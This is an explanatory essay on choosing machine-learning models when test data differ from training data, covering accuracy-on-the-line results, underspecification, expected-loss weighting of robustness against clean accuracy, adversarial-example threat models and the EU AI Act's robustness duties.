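Miller and colleagues offer a simple model of how the line could arise. Two classes have labels $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, and the inputs in each class follow a bell curve in many dimensions, centred on $\mu y$ with standard deviation $\sigma$. A linear classifier scores an input by its position along a direction $\theta$ of length 1, and its clean accuracy is $\Phi(\theta\cdot\mu/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ converts a probit back into an accuracy. The shift multiplies the class centre by $\alpha$, moves it a distance $\beta$ in a random direction $\Delta$, and multiplies the standard deviation by $\gamma$. Substituting the new centre and spread gives

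$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{shifted accuracy})=\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{clean accuracy})+\frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\,\theta\cdot\Delta.$$

In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any direction fixed in advance. The last term is therefore close to zero, and all the classifiers fall near one line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$.

This argument holds only if the shift is unrelated to what the classifiers have learned. If the shift acts on features that some classifiers use heavily and others ignore, $\theta\cdot\Delta$ differs from one classifier to the next and the points scatter. They can also scatter when the shift changes the relative spread of the features. When Miller and colleagues added the same amount of random noise to every pixel of CIFAR-10 images, R² was only 0.44. It rose to 0.93 when they used noise with the same pattern of variation as the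 images.

Their clearest exception was Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals that classifiers check for breast cancer that has spread. The models are tested on images from a new hospital, which stains and scans its slides differently. Among models with 95% clean accuracy, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is chance level, to 95%. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the variation.

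### What it costs to choose by validation accuracy

Developers care less about R² than about how much accuracy on shifted data they lose by choosing a model using clean data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, measured something close to this with DomainBed, a test suite for methods that train on several data sources and must then work on a new one. They ran nine methods on seven image collections, held out one source at a time, and tried 20 random settings for each method. They repeated everything three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

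They compared three ways of choosing among the 20 settings. The first is to use validation data from the training sources, which amounts to choosing by clean accuracy. The second is to hold out each training source in turn, train on the others, and choose the setting with the best average accuracy on the held-out sources. The third, called an "oracle", is to use data from the hidden source, which a real developer would not have. The table shows accuracy on the hidden source for ordinary training, which minimizes the average error over all the training data.

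| How the settings were chosen | All seven collections | Colored MNIST | Wildlife cameras | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 67.0 | 52.0 | 47.2 | 74.0 |
| Held-out training sources | 63.8 | 34.2 | 46.2 | 73.2 |
| Oracle | 68.9 | 58.5 | 52.7 | 74.3 |

Choosing by clean accuracy came within half a point of the oracle, on average, on five of the seven collections. Almost all of the oracle's advantage comes from the wildlife photographs and Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which the relation between colour and label changes from source to source. The oracle's score is not a strict upper limit, because Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz restricted it to the final version of each network.

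Validating on held-out sources did slightly worse than validating on clean accuracy on most collections and much worse on Colored MNIST, even though it tests how well settings transfer to new data. The training sources may not differ from each other in the same way that they differ from the next source, so a developer can optimize for the wrong shift.

Colored MNIST also shows that choosing settings by clean accuracy can hide a good method's advantage. Invariant risk minimization, which trains a model to use features whose relation to the label is the same in every source, scored 51.8% with settings chosen by clean accuracy, while ordinary training scored 52.0%. With the oracle's settings, invariant risk minimization scored 70.2% and ordinary training scored 58.5%.

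However, no method beat ordinary training by more than a point on average across all seven collections under any of these selection rules. DomainBed has since grown to 14 methods, and *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) says DomainBed's main lesson is that earlier reported gains came largely from inconsistent evaluation. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that every selection rule assumes something about the new source that the training data cannot confirm, and they do not conclude that clean accuracy is the right criterion.

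### When higher clean accuracy means lower shifted accuracy

On Camelyon17, models with higher ordinary accuracy can even be less accurate under distribution shift. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) started with ten copies of DenseNet-121, an image network, that the dataset's creators had trained from different random seeds. They froze all but the last layer of each network and retrained that layer with ten new seeds for one to ten epochs, which gave 1,000 models.

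They then trained another 24,000 last layers that were meant to differ from one another. Each run trained 24 classifiers $g_1,\dots,g_{24}$ together on the frozen network's features $h$, and added a penalty to the usual loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{classification}}+\lambda\sum_{x}\sum_{i<j}\nabla_h g_i(h)\cdot\nabla_h g_j(h).$$

The gradient $\nabla_h g_i(h)$ measures how strongly classifier $i$'s winning score responds to each feature. The product of two classifiers' gradients is large when both classifiers respond to the same features, so the penalty pushes the classifiers to rely on different ones.

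For nearly all of the ten networks, ordinary retraining for more epochs slightly raised clean accuracy but lowered accuracy at the new hospital. The diverse models covered a much wider range and showed the pattern more clearly. In several plots, accuracy at the new hospital first rose with clean accuracy and then fell, so a developer who kept raising clean accuracy would go past the model that performed best there.

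Teney and colleagues explain this by distinguishing *invariant* features, whose relation to the correct answer is the same everywhere, from *spurious* features, whose relation to it changes with the source. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of photos of cows on grass and camels on sand. A model can learn to recognize the grass, and it will then label any animal on grass a cow.

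A model can have better clean accuracy and still be less robust, as a small numerical example shows. Suppose a model predicts a quantity $y$, and an invariant feature $x$ gives $y$ with an error of variance 1. A spurious feature $z$ equals $y$ plus independent noise, which also has variance 1 in the training data. Predicting $y$ from $x$ alone gives a mean squared error of 1 at every source. In the training data, the best linear prediction from both features is their average, $(x+z)/2$, which has a mean squared error of 0.5. Ordinary training will find this average, and it will also have the lower error on clean test data.

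At a new source, let the noise in $z$ have variance $v$. The error of the average becomes

$$\frac{1+v}{4}.$$

With $v=9$, the error on shifted data is 2.5, so the model that had half the other's error on clean data now has two and a half times its error. With $v=2$, the shifted error is 0.75, and using the spurious feature still helps. The ranking reverses only when $v$ exceeds 3. Teney and colleagues extend this result to linear regression with many features. They prove that adding a spurious feature lowers the clean error and raises the shifted error if the feature's reliability changes enough.

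The trend therefore depends on the size of the shift. Mild shifts leave most shortcuts useful, which would explain the tight linear trends on newly collected versions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Teney and colleagues propose that as the shift grows, the linear trend breaks down, then reverses, and finally every model has low accuracy. They describe this ordering as informal.

Noisy data can also reverse the ranking. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noise combined with many irrelevant features can make the correlation between ordinary accuracy and robustness negative. Any dataset with unreliable labels is worth checking for this combination.

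### Whether earlier studies sampled too narrowly

Wenzel and colleagues (2022), in *Assaying Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, fine-tuned many networks on many datasets and saw no downward trends, in which more accurate models are less robust. Some of their plots had no clear trend, and others were vertical, with models that had similar clean accuracy but very different accuracy on shifted data. Teney and colleagues attribute the absence of downward trends to the choice of models. When they plotted only their own ordinary models trained for ten epochs, with all ten networks on one plot, a vertical line replaced the downward trends.

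This shows that the usual design can miss a downward pattern, but not that it did so on the datasets where Wenzel and colleagues found a rising line. The objection is weaker still against Miller and colleagues, who tested CIFAR-10 networks after every epoch and varied both the settings and the amount of data. They repeated this on satellite images and several other shifts and got the same result, and they had already identified Camelyon17 as an exception. However, they did not train models to differ from one another.

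The downward patterns are also uneven. On Camelyon17, the ordinary models span such a narrow range of clean accuracy that some of the patterns are visible only in enlarged plots. The diverse models span more, but few developers would have models like these among their candidates. Teney and colleagues report inverse patterns on four of five further datasets, and these too vary in strength:

| Task | Shift or measure | Pattern |
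|---|---|---|
| Sorting abstracts of scientific papers into 172 categories | Papers from another period | Clear trade-off, both within and between training methods |
| Telling two classes of birds apart | Backgrounds swapped between the classes | Inverse pattern |
| Detecting toxic comments | Accuracy on the worst-served group | Pronounced after full fine-tuning, minimal when only the last layer was trained |
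| Classifying yearbook portraits as male or female | Portraits from another period | Mostly rising, with a small trade-off among the best models |
| Predicting hospital readmission | Records from another period | Mostly rising |

The bird images are artificial, with misleading backgrounds pasted in. For the birds and the comments, the vertical axis shows worst-group accuracy, so part of the pattern may come from comparing an average with a minimum. The scientific abstracts are the most persuasive case, because the only shift is the passage of time and the training methods are ordinary.

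The narrow range of clean accuracy on Camelyon17 helps someone choosing a model. If the candidates differ by a fraction of a point in clean accuracy and by many points at the new hospital, choosing the more robust one gives up almost no clean accuracy. The decision is the same whether the plot shows a vertical line or a slight downward slope, because in both cases clean accuracy is useless for ranking the candidates and only a test on shifted data can separate them.

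A larger trade-off appears when developers train models to avoid shortcuts. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), researchers fine-tuned two models that answer questions about images, Llama-3.2-11B-vision-instruct and Qwen2.5-vl-7b-instruct. They raised the proportion of training examples with misleading cues from 0% to 100% and tested the models on kinds of cue absent from the training examples. As the proportion rose, both models answered more of the misleading questions correctly and fewer of the ordinary ones.

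### Equal clean accuracy, unequal shifted accuracy

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure *underspecified* if it could return many different models with nearly the same clean accuracy. For example, if every cow in the training data stands on grass, a model that recognizes cows and a model that recognizes grass score the same. The random seed alone may determine which one the developer gets.

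They contrast this with a *structural* conflict, in which the most accurate model on clean data has to use a spurious feature. Their example is a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around lesions they already think are cancerous. The marks may carry information missing from the rest of the picture, so ignoring them lowers clean accuracy. But the marks will be absent if the network examines patients before the surgeon does.

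A developer can often tell these situations apart by retraining the same method with several seeds. If the networks perform similarly on clean data but differ widely on shifted data, the method is underspecified, and one of them may already be a good model. If the conflict is structural, all the networks should have much the same defect, and more seeds will not help. The developer then has to change the data or the training method, which will probably lower clean accuracy.

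Whether a developer must give up clean accuracy to gain robustness depends on whether poor robustness comes from underspecification or from a structural conflict between the two goals. D'Amour and colleagues suggest that steering an underspecified method towards more credible models need not reduce clean accuracy. Requiring a minimum accuracy on shifted data would then remove bad models without such a loss. Under a structural conflict, the same requirement lowers clean accuracy, and someone has to decide whether the added robustness justifies the loss.

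### Benchmarks that cannot show a conflict

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that many popular benchmarks show the rising line because they contain no harmful change in spurious features. If cows appear on grass in both the training and test pictures, a model that relies on grass will do well on both sets. The benchmark then measures ordinary accuracy on slightly different pictures, so a high score is no evidence that the model avoids shortcuts.

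The rising line still holds for the shifts that produce it. A developer whose new data will also have cows on grass can safely use a model that relies on grass. The disagreement is about which shifts will occur in use, and that can't be determined from a benchmark that shows a line for one kind of shift.

An average over a test set can hide a reversal too. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use a procedure called OODSelect to find groups of shifted examples on which higher ordinary accuracy no longer goes with higher accuracy under shift. According to MIT IMES's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, they trained thousands of models on data from one source and looked for examples from another source that the most accurate models tended to get wrong. They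 separated these from examples that are simply hard to classify. A hospital could therefore find that more accurate models do better on its patients as a whole, while the model with the best average fails one group of them.

Anyone who searches thousands of examples for groups that show a reversal will find some by chance. Such a group is convincing only if the reversal also appears in models that weren't used in the search. It also helps if the examples in the group share a recognizable feature, as Salaudeen and colleagues report for the groups they found.

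Pre-training adds another difficulty, because a test set from a new source may not be new to a model trained on much of the web. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) trained CLIP, a model that learns from images paired with text, on web images of only one broad type, either natural photographs or renditions such as drawings. CLIP's ability to handle the other type fell to about the level of models trained on ImageNet. At least some of its apparent robustness therefore came from having seen similar pictures in training. A web-trained candidate can beat another on a public shifted test for that reason alone, and the advantage may vanish on a clinic's own images.

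### Whether one shifted test predicts another

Testing candidates on shifted data is less useful if success on one shift is a poor predictor of success on another. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) studied this with language models in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*. They fine-tuned models from two families, OPT and OLMo2, to judge how one sentence relates to another, for instance whether the first implies the second. They used up to 128 examples from one dataset for fine-tuning and tested the models on seven others.

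Results on two shifted tests will usually correlate because a better model does better on both. To remove this effect, Boglioni and colleagues saved each model at several points during fine-tuning and fitted curves to its saved versions to predict its accuracy on each shifted test. They then calculated a version of effective robustness, the model's actual accuracy minus the predicted accuracy. If the curves predict 70% on one test and 60% on another, and the model scores 75% and 57%, the differences are +5 and −3 percentage points. A *partial correlation* measures whether these differences tend to rise and fall together during fine-tuning.

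No general pattern emerged. Two tests could have a strong positive partial correlation for one model and a negative one for another, and larger models were no more consistent. The accuracies of the largest model in each family, fine-tuned on a dataset called SNLI, show what this means for selection:

| Test | OPT 30B (%) | OLMo2 32B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (clean) | 96.1 | 98.0 |
| MNLI | 86.0 | 84.1 |
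| SciTail | 76.8 | 60.7 |
| RTE | 70.7 | 70.9 |
| HANS | 58.8 | 66.7 |
| ANLI | 53.0 | 65.4 |
| WNLI | 52.0 | 73.9 |
| PAWS | 49.7 | 69.6 |

A developer who tested only on SciTail would choose OPT, which leads by 16 points there, and one who tested only on PAWS would choose OLMo2, which leads by 20. Choosing by clean accuracy also leads to OLMo2, which is at least as good on most of the tests but a poor choice if the real inputs resemble SciTail.

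The partial correlations are weaker evidence than these accuracies. Guessing scores 50% on every test, and the OPT models score close to that on WNLI, ANLI and PAWS. When a model is mostly guessing, changes in its score are largely noise, which won't correlate with its scores on other tests. The study also covers only one task, very small training sets, and models from 2022 and 2024 with up to about 30 billion parameters. It gives a good reason to use several shifted tests, but it doesn't show how often results would disagree for current models on other tasks.

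### Plotting the candidates

A developer with a modest amount of labelled data from a new source can test whether clean accuracy is a usable guide to accuracy on that source. The test needs a varied sample of candidates, with different designs, different pre-training, several seeds of each, and versions saved early and late in training. The developer has to draw this sample before ranking candidates on clean accuracy, which screening procedures often do in their early rounds. If only candidates with 98% or 99% clean accuracy remain, the range is too narrow to show whether clean accuracy predicts accuracy on the new source.

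The developer then plots clean accuracy against shifted accuracy, preferably on probit scales, and gives each training run its own colour so that a fall within one run is not lost among the others. The shape suggests what to do next:

| Shape of the plot | Likely reason | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Tight rising line, even among the best candidates | Mild shift | Choose by clean accuracy for this and similar shifts |
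| Vertical strip | Underspecification | Choose by shifted accuracy, at almost no cost |
| Falling line, or a rise followed by a fall | Spurious features that mislead at the new source | Decide how much clean accuracy to give up |
| Flat line at low accuracy | Severe shift | Collect data from the new source or change the method |
| No clear trend | Underspecification on a difficult task | Measure both accuracies for every serious candidate |

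The plotted accuracies need error bars. With 500 shifted images and an accuracy of 80%, the 95% interval extends about 3.5 percentage points either way, which can hide a real linear trend or suggest a false one. With only 20 independent candidates, a correlation below about 0.45 could also easily be due to chance. Checkpoints from the same training run do not count as independent.

Besides the correlation, the developer can calculate how much shifted accuracy they would lose by choosing the candidate with the highest clean accuracy. Of the four invented candidates in the table of clean and shifted accuracies, A has the highest clean accuracy and gets 60% on the new camera, while C gets 84%, so the loss is 24 points. With real data, the developer should use half of the shifted images to find the best candidate and the other half to score both that candidate and the one with the highest clean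 accuracy, so that luck does not inflate the loss. If data from a second new source are available, the developer should repeat the plot with them, because candidates that fall on a line under one shift may not do so under another.

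## How much weight robustness should get

When no candidate leads on both clean and shifted accuracy, a developer has to decide how much of one to give up for the other. The right trade-off depends on how often shifted inputs will arrive and how much worse an error on a shifted input is than an error on a clean one. Accuracy tests don't measure either of these factors, and much of the disagreement about robustness is about them or about whether anyone can know them in advance.

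### Deriving the weight from expected loss

Suppose a share $p$ of the inputs in use are shifted, and an error on a shifted input costs $k$ times as much as an error on an ordinary one. If a candidate has clean accuracy $a$ and shifted accuracy $s$, its expected loss per input, counted in ordinary errors, is

$$(1-p)(1-a)+pk(1-s).$$

Dividing by $(1-p)+pk$, which is the same for every candidate, leaves the ranking unchanged and turns the loss into $(1-w)(1-a)+w(1-s)$, where

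$$w=\frac{pk}{(1-p)+pk}.$$

The candidate with the highest weighted accuracy, $(1-w)a+ws$, therefore has the lowest expected loss. If an error is equally harmful everywhere, $k=1$ and $w=p$.

Of the four invented candidates, A has 96% clean accuracy and 60% shifted accuracy, B has 93% and 80%, C has 90% and 84%, and D has 89% and 78%. B gains 20 points of shifted accuracy over A and loses 3 points of clean accuracy, so it is better than A when $20w>3(1-w)$, which means a weight $w$ on shifted accuracy above 3/23, or about 13%. C gains 4 points of shifted accuracy over B and loses 3 points of clean accuracy, so it is better than B when $w$ is above 3/7, or about 43%. D is not on the Pareto front, so it is not the best choice at any weight.

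Now suppose a clinic expects 5% of its photographs to come from the new camera. An error on one of these costs ten times as much, perhaps because the camera is at a remote site where no specialist checks the result. The weight is then 34%, and B wins. For 1,000 photographs, the expected results are:

| Candidate | Errors on 950 ordinary images | Errors on 50 images from the new camera | Total errors | Total cost |
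|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 38 | 20 | 58 | 238 |
| B | 66.5 | 10 | 76.5 | 166.5 |
| C | 95 | 8 | 103 | 175 |
| D | 104.5 | 11 | 115.5 | 214.5 |

A makes the fewest errors but has the highest cost. C's cost is only 5% higher than B's, so a slightly higher $p$ or $k$ would change the choice from B to C.

When a model will face several kinds of shift, each kind gets a weight proportional to its share of the inputs times the harm caused by an error on it. A clinic that expects two new cameras should treat them as separate shifts, because the best model for one may do poorly on the other.

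The formula assumes that $k$ is the same for every candidate. This assumption can fail if a shift changes the kind of error a model makes. When the glaucoma detector described earlier was used on a new camera, most of its extra errors were probably false alarms. Another detector might miss diseased eyes instead, which is more harmful. When candidates differ in this way, the developer should assign each kind of error its own loss and add up the expected losses directly.

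### What other rules would choose

Many developers use a simpler rule than expected loss. On the same four candidates, the common rules disagree:

| Rule | Choice |
|---|---|
| Expected loss with $p=5\%$ and $k=10$ | B |
| Equal weights | C |
| Shifted accuracy of at least 75%, then the best clean accuracy | B |
| Most robust candidate within 3 points of the best clean accuracy | B |
| Most robust candidate within 6 points of the best clean accuracy | C |
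| Best worst case (the higher of the candidates' lower accuracies) | C |
| Best clean accuracy, with robustness used only to break ties | A |

Equal weights reflect a judgment about how much each kind of error matters, even though they may look neutral. If 5% of inputs are shifted, a 50% weight on robustness makes an error on one of them count 19 times as much as an ordinary error. Equal weights also give a close result, with C averaging 87% and B 86.5%.

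Using robustness only to break ties gives it almost no weight, which is right when the plot of clean against shifted accuracy is a vertical strip. How often the tie-break applies depends on what counts as a tie. The 3-point gap between A and B is unlikely to be chance with 1,000 clean test images, but it could easily be with 200, and a developer who treats such gaps as ties would then choose B.

With a limit on lost clean accuracy, adding a candidate can change which model is chosen, even if the new candidate isn't chosen itself. Suppose a developer adds a candidate with 97% clean and 40% shifted accuracy. The best clean accuracy rises from 96% to 97%, so "within 3 points" now means at least 94%. This excludes B, and the rule picks A, although neither model has changed. The developer can avoid this by measuring the loss from a fixed reference, such as the model already in use.

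### Perturbations that rarely happen

Robustness to perturbations that hardly ever occur in use deserves little weight. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues made this argument about defences for image classifiers in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018). Nearly all the defence papers they surveyed assumed an attacker who receives a random input and may change it only slightly. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product where an attacker would have to make an undetectable change, but found no compelling example.

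Real attackers usually have easier options than making tiny changes to pixels. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over or cover it with a bag, without knowing anything about machine learning. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match can crop the picture or film a television screen to evade detection, because viewers will tolerate the result. Resistance to tiny pixel changes doesn't protect against any of these attacks. Cars must also cope with signs that have blown over, so Gilmer and colleagues doubt the value of a classifier that resists tiny changes but reads ordinary signs less well.

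The same paper also tested what was then the best defence against small pixel changes on handwritten digits. Altering only the background, which left the digit readable, reduced the defence's accuracy to 0%. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also caused errors, after a median of six tries and without access to the model's internals. The defence's high robust accuracy under one threat model gave almost no protection against attacks outside that threat model.

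Lower clean accuracy can help an attacker, who can submit unaltered inputs and wait for a mistake. Gilmer and colleagues call this a *test set attack*. It takes 25 tries on average against candidate A, which gets 4% of ordinary images wrong, but 10 against candidate C, which gets 10% wrong. They conclude that developers should assume a loss of clean accuracy makes a system less secure, and should have to justify any such loss.

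Ian Goodfellow, one of the five authors, disagrees with part of this in the same paper. He thinks the number of errors matters less for security than how easily an attacker can find and repeat them. A small alteration that reliably fools many models is more useful to an attacker than an occasional natural mistake. He would set the trade-off by approximating the conditions in which the model will be used, since it is usually too optimistic to assume there is never an attacker and too pessimistic to assume there always is.

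The paper illustrates this with a break-even calculation like the one for A and B. One of its models uses adversarial logit pairing, which trains a network to give similar outputs for an image and its attacked version. This model beats an undefended one only if attackers of the tested kind are present at least 7.1% of the time. In the CIFAR-10 networks of Tsipras and colleagues, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 12.6 points and raised robust accuracy by 41.9, so the break-even rate is 23%. Both rates assume that all errors are equally harmful. If an error under attack is ten times as harmful, they fall to about 0.8% and 3%.

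A break-even point is too low if the robust accuracy used to calculate it is overstated. For example, if B's accuracy on the second measure were 70% instead of 80%, the break-even weight between A and B would be 23%, up from 13%. *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018) warns that logit pairing methods can cause the attacks that evaluators use to give misleading results. *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) re-examined the claimed robustness of one such method, using an attacker with full access to the model.

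The argument is convincing against using resistance to tiny pixel changes as a general measure of security. It is much weaker against testing on a new hospital or camera, where the shift is known to occur. Gilmer and colleagues themselves recommend work on naturally occurring changes, such as objects moving in the background of a scene. Their survey of attackers is eight years old, so a developer should check how people attack the particular product today. The value of $p$ must describe the perturbation being tested, and for some tests it will be close to zero.

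### Attackers and minimum standards

Expected loss treats $p$ as a fixed property of the job, but attackers are more likely to target a model that is easy to fool. A simple model of their incentives leads to a robustness floor. Suppose each attempt costs the attacker $c$ and each success is worth $g$. If $s$ is the model's accuracy under attack, an attempt is profitable on average when

$$(1-s)\,g>c,\qquad\text{or}\qquad s<1-\frac{c}{g}.$$

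If a successful attack is worth four times the cost of an attempt, attacks stop being profitable once robust accuracy reaches 75%. Suppose each invented candidate's second accuracy is its accuracy under attack. A, at 60%, would attract attackers, but B and C would not. C's extra 4 points would add no protection against these attackers, so the developer should choose B for its higher clean accuracy. Applying the robustness floor and then choosing the highest clean accuracy gives the same answer.

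Attackers differ in their costs and in what they gain, so the threshold is less sharp in practice. An attacker with free, unlimited attempts will eventually get past any model with less than 100% robust accuracy. Banning accounts or limiting the number of attempts raises $c$ and may help more than a few more points of robustness. Gilmer and colleagues similarly note that an imperfect malware detector can be useful if it relies on features that are expensive for attackers to change.

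The estimate of $s$ should also reflect what the attacker wants and can do. *Selecting Models based on the Risk of Damage Caused by Adversarial Attacks* (2023) estimates the probability of success by simulating the attacker. The evaluator samples images the attacker would be interested in, applies the attacks possible with the attacker's access to the model, and looks for the smallest change to each image that works. Averaging over all test images could give a misleading threshold if attackers care about only a few kinds of image.

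A floor can also be justified when there is no attacker. With a weight of 10%, A has the lower expected loss, although it gets 40% of the pictures from the new camera wrong. Those errors harm the patients photographed with that camera, while patients elsewhere benefit from A's higher clean accuracy. Anyone who thinks that a large benefit to one group cannot make up for very poor diagnosis in another needs a minimum standard for each group. Raising $k$ is a poor substitute, because at any finite $k$ a large enough gain in clean accuracy can still outweigh the harm. A very large $k$ also trades away clean accuracy for small gains in robustness after the model has become safe enough.

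The exact level of a floor can decide which model is chosen, which is a weakness of using one. A floor above 60% and up to 80% selects B, one above 80% and up to 84% selects C, and a higher one rejects every candidate. A developer who sets the floor after seeing the scores can use it to pick almost any model they prefer, so developers should set it beforehand and base it on something such as the attacker's costs or the current system's performance.

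The number of test images also affects the choice. If B scores 80% on 500 shifted images, the lower end of its 95% interval is about 76.5%, so B clears a floor of 75% with some confidence. If B scores 80% on 200 images, the lower end is about 74.5%. A developer who requires the whole interval to clear the floor would then reject B and choose C, whose interval starts at about 79%.

### Accuracy and robustness in EU law

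The EU AI Act treats accuracy and robustness as separate duties for high-risk systems. The text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page requires "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout a system's life. These systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and must resist outsiders' attempts to exploit their weaknesses. Where appropriate, developers must take measures against inputs designed to cause mistakes.

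The article resembles a set of minimum requirements, since high accuracy alone does not satisfy the robustness duty, but it gives no minimum scores or weights. Requiring an "appropriate" level of each quality allows a developer to balance the two. However, "as resilient as possible", read literally, would favour C over B whatever the loss of clean accuracy. The instructions for use must declare accuracy levels and metrics, but the article has no equivalent sentence for robustness. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions.

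These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment or credit assessment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026). The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), cites delays in preparing technical standards among its reasons. Once the EU publishes those standards, systems that follow them will be presumed to meet the corresponding duties. Until then, developers have to set and defend their own minimum levels.

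### Limiting the loss of clean accuracy

A developer may know how much clean accuracy they can give up but not how often attacks will occur. *Exploring the Hyperparameter Landscape of Adversarial Robustness* (Duesterwald, Murthi and colleagues, 2019) presents a selection rule for this case. The user sets the largest acceptable loss of clean accuracy compared with ordinary training, and the search returns the most robust hyperparameter setting within that limit.

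They applied the rule to adversarial training on handwritten digits (MNIST) and house numbers (SVHN). The search covered two settings: the share of training images replaced with attacked versions, and the largest change allowed in those versions. These are the results after trying 50 combinations on a regular grid:

| Dataset | Allowed loss of clean accuracy | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
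|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary training | 99.8 | 17.6 |
| MNIST | 1.6 points | 98.0 | 92.7 |
| MNIST | No limit | 97.4 | 93.4 |
| SVHN | Ordinary training | 99.3 | 0.4 |
| SVHN | 14 points | 85.6 | 38.3 |
| SVHN | No limit | 70.9 | 40.0 |

On house numbers, searching without the limit lowered clean accuracy by another 14.7 points and raised robust accuracy by only 1.7, which is worthwhile only if robustness has a weight of at least 90%. But even the setting chosen with the limit beats ordinary training only when the weight is above 27%, compared with about 2% on digits. A 14-point limit may therefore be far too loose for a developer who expects few attacks, and applying the rule won't show this, because it gives up as much clean accuracy as the user allows.

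The digit model lost about 1.8 points on the test images, slightly more than its limit of 1.6. Duesterwald and colleagues tuned the settings on separate validation images, so chance differences between the two sets could explain the excess. A developer with a strict limit should leave a margin. When limits are tight, a search can also fail to find any acceptable setting. This sometimes happened with two of the three search strategies, which then needed repeated runs.

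### Weights hidden inside a score

Combined scores often contain a weight that is hard to see. Bennabhaktula, Alegre and colleagues (2024), in *PushPull-Net*, changed the first layer of an image network to make it less sensitive to noise and other corruption. The change usually raised clean error when they set its strength high, so they proposed a score for the net benefit compared with the unmodified network:

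$$R_{\text{net}}=\frac12\left(\frac{E_0-E}{E_0}+\beta\,\frac{C_0-C}{C_0}\right).$$

Here $E$ is the error on clean images, $C$ is the average error on corrupted ones, and $E_0$ and $C_0$ are the same errors for the unmodified network. A positive score means the new network is better overall. Bennabhaktula and colleagues describe $\beta=1$ as giving equal weight to robustness and accuracy. Because errors on corrupted images are harder to reduce, they also offer the alternative $\beta=C_0/E_0$, which was 2.81 in their experiment.

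Translating $\beta$ into the weight $w$ changes how these options look. If $\beta=C_0/E_0$, the $C_0$ in the second term cancels, and the score becomes

$$R_{\text{net}}=\frac{(E_0-E)+(C_0-C)}{2E_0}.$$

A one-point reduction in either error now counts the same, so the supposed allowance for difficulty amounts to a 50% weight on robustness. With $\beta=1$, the score compares percentage reductions, so one point of clean error counts 2.81 times as much as one point of corruption error, and the weight on robustness is only 26%.

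This changes the conclusion about the new layer. Bennabhaktula and colleagues find that almost all versions beat the unmodified network with $\beta=2.81$. With $\beta=1$, they point to one version that still does, in which the network learns the strength of the effect during training. Even with $\beta=2.81$, the result looks less favourable in their averages for versions with a fixed strength. Clean error rose by 4 to 5 points and corruption error fell by roughly 4, which is about break-even or slightly worse.

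The weight also depends on the reference model. If A, with errors of 4% and 40%, is the reference for the invented candidates, $\beta=1$ gives robustness a weight of 9% and selects A. The difficulty-adjusted $\beta$ is 10, which gives a weight of 50% and selects C. Difficulty may matter to a researcher judging how impressive an improvement is, but it doesn't change how much a patient benefits from avoiding an error. For model selection, it is therefore better to base the weight on $p$ and $k$.

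### Setting a target loss

*Robust satisficing* asks the developer for an acceptable loss in place of a forecast of the shift. Cetinkaya, Agirman and Tekin (2026), in *Robust Satisficing Ensemble*, use it to combine existing models, but the same idea can rank single candidates. The developer sets a target loss $\tau$ for ordinary conditions. For each candidate, the method finds the smallest slope $\kappa$ that satisfies

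$$\text{loss under shift}\;\le\;\tau+\kappa\times\text{size of the shift}$$

for every shift under consideration. It selects the candidate with the smallest $\kappa$, which Cetinkaya and colleagues call its *fragility*. A candidate that misses the target under ordinary conditions has infinite fragility.

For the invented candidates, the size of the shift can be the share of pictures from the new camera, from 0 to 1, and the loss can be the percentage of errors. As the share grows from 0 to 1, A's loss rises from 4 to 40, B's from 7 to 20, and C's from 10 to 16. A target of 8 excludes C and D, which start at 10 and 11. B needs a slope of 12 to get from the target to its loss of 20 when every picture comes from the new camera, and A needs 32, so B wins. With a target of 11, the slopes are 29 for A, 9 for B and 5 for C, so C wins.

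In this example, the rule picks the candidate with the best shifted accuracy among those that meet the target, which is the same as limiting the loss of clean accuracy. The two rules can pick different models when there are many possible shifts of different sizes, because a small shift then raises $\kappa$ more than a large shift that does the same damage. A sensible target also normally rules out useless but stable models, such as a classifier that gives the same answer for every picture.

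The usual alternative is to minimize the worst loss over all shifts up to a chosen size. Cetinkaya and colleagues object that this limit may be too small to include the shift that actually occurs, or so large that the choice is overly cautious. Among the invented candidates, the worst-case rule selects A if the new camera's share can be at most 13%, B for limits between 13% and 43%, and C for higher limits. These thresholds are also the break-even points for expected loss with $k=1$, so the developer has to make much the same guess about the shift with either method.

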